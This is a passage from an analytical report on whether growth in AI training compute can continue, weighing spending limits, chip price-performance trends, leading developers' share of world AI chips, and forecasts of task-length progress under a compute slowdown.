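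Estimates of how much larger training runs can become are hard to reconcile. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for roughly another 10,000-fold increase before power and other constraints take effect. At fivefold growth a year, the recent rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that would take less than six years. But the 2030 supercomputer in Pilz and colleagues' projection is only 100 times as fast as Colossus. If training runs also became five times as long, the largest would grow 500-fold. Reaching 10,000-fold would require linking about 20 such machines or using the hardware much more efficiently. Longer runs can't fill the gap, because at the recent growth of 1.4-fold a year in training time, the largest run in 2030 would already last about 16 months.

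### Continuity or a break

The case for continuity is strongest for price-performance. Computing has become cheaper since the 1940s through several complete changes of technology, and Farmer and Lafond's tests suggest that long trends in cost usually persist. When one approach reaches a limit, engineers often find another, as when AI developers moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips and then to TPUs. Companies have also already ordered chips and begun building data centres, which is a more concrete reason to expect total capacity to grow over the next few years.

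But growth in training compute depends mainly on spending, and spending can't outgrow the economy for long. The 2025 safety report estimates that each year a dollar buys only 1.35 times as much computing as the year before. If the hardware cost of the largest AI supercomputer keeps growing 1.9-fold a year from its current $7 billion, Carey's method shows it reaching 1% of today's US GDP in early 2031.

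Epoch AI makes a similar argument about the leading developers. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so OpenAI could expand partly by taking a larger share. If the two leading developers had 20% of the world's AI computing and kept growing a third faster than the total, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth.

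In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used OpenAI's reported spending forecasts to project that the company's computing would grow at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. The projected slowdown would delay AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

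Those delays depend on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that the pace of research depends on computing for experiments and not on the number of researchers, human or artificial. That assumption may not hold. If AI systems can improve algorithms without much more hardware, capabilities could improve faster even as the growth of computing slows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives roughly even odds that such a feedback loop would speed up progress. Even a correct forecast of hardware may therefore lead to a poor forecast of AI, as it would have in Go.

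A slowdown in spending would also take years to show up fully in the amount of computing available. Suppose the total computing power of the world's AI chips has just tripled in a year, and spending then stops growing while each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. If no chips are retired, the total still grows by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third, with the growth rate gradually approaching 30%.
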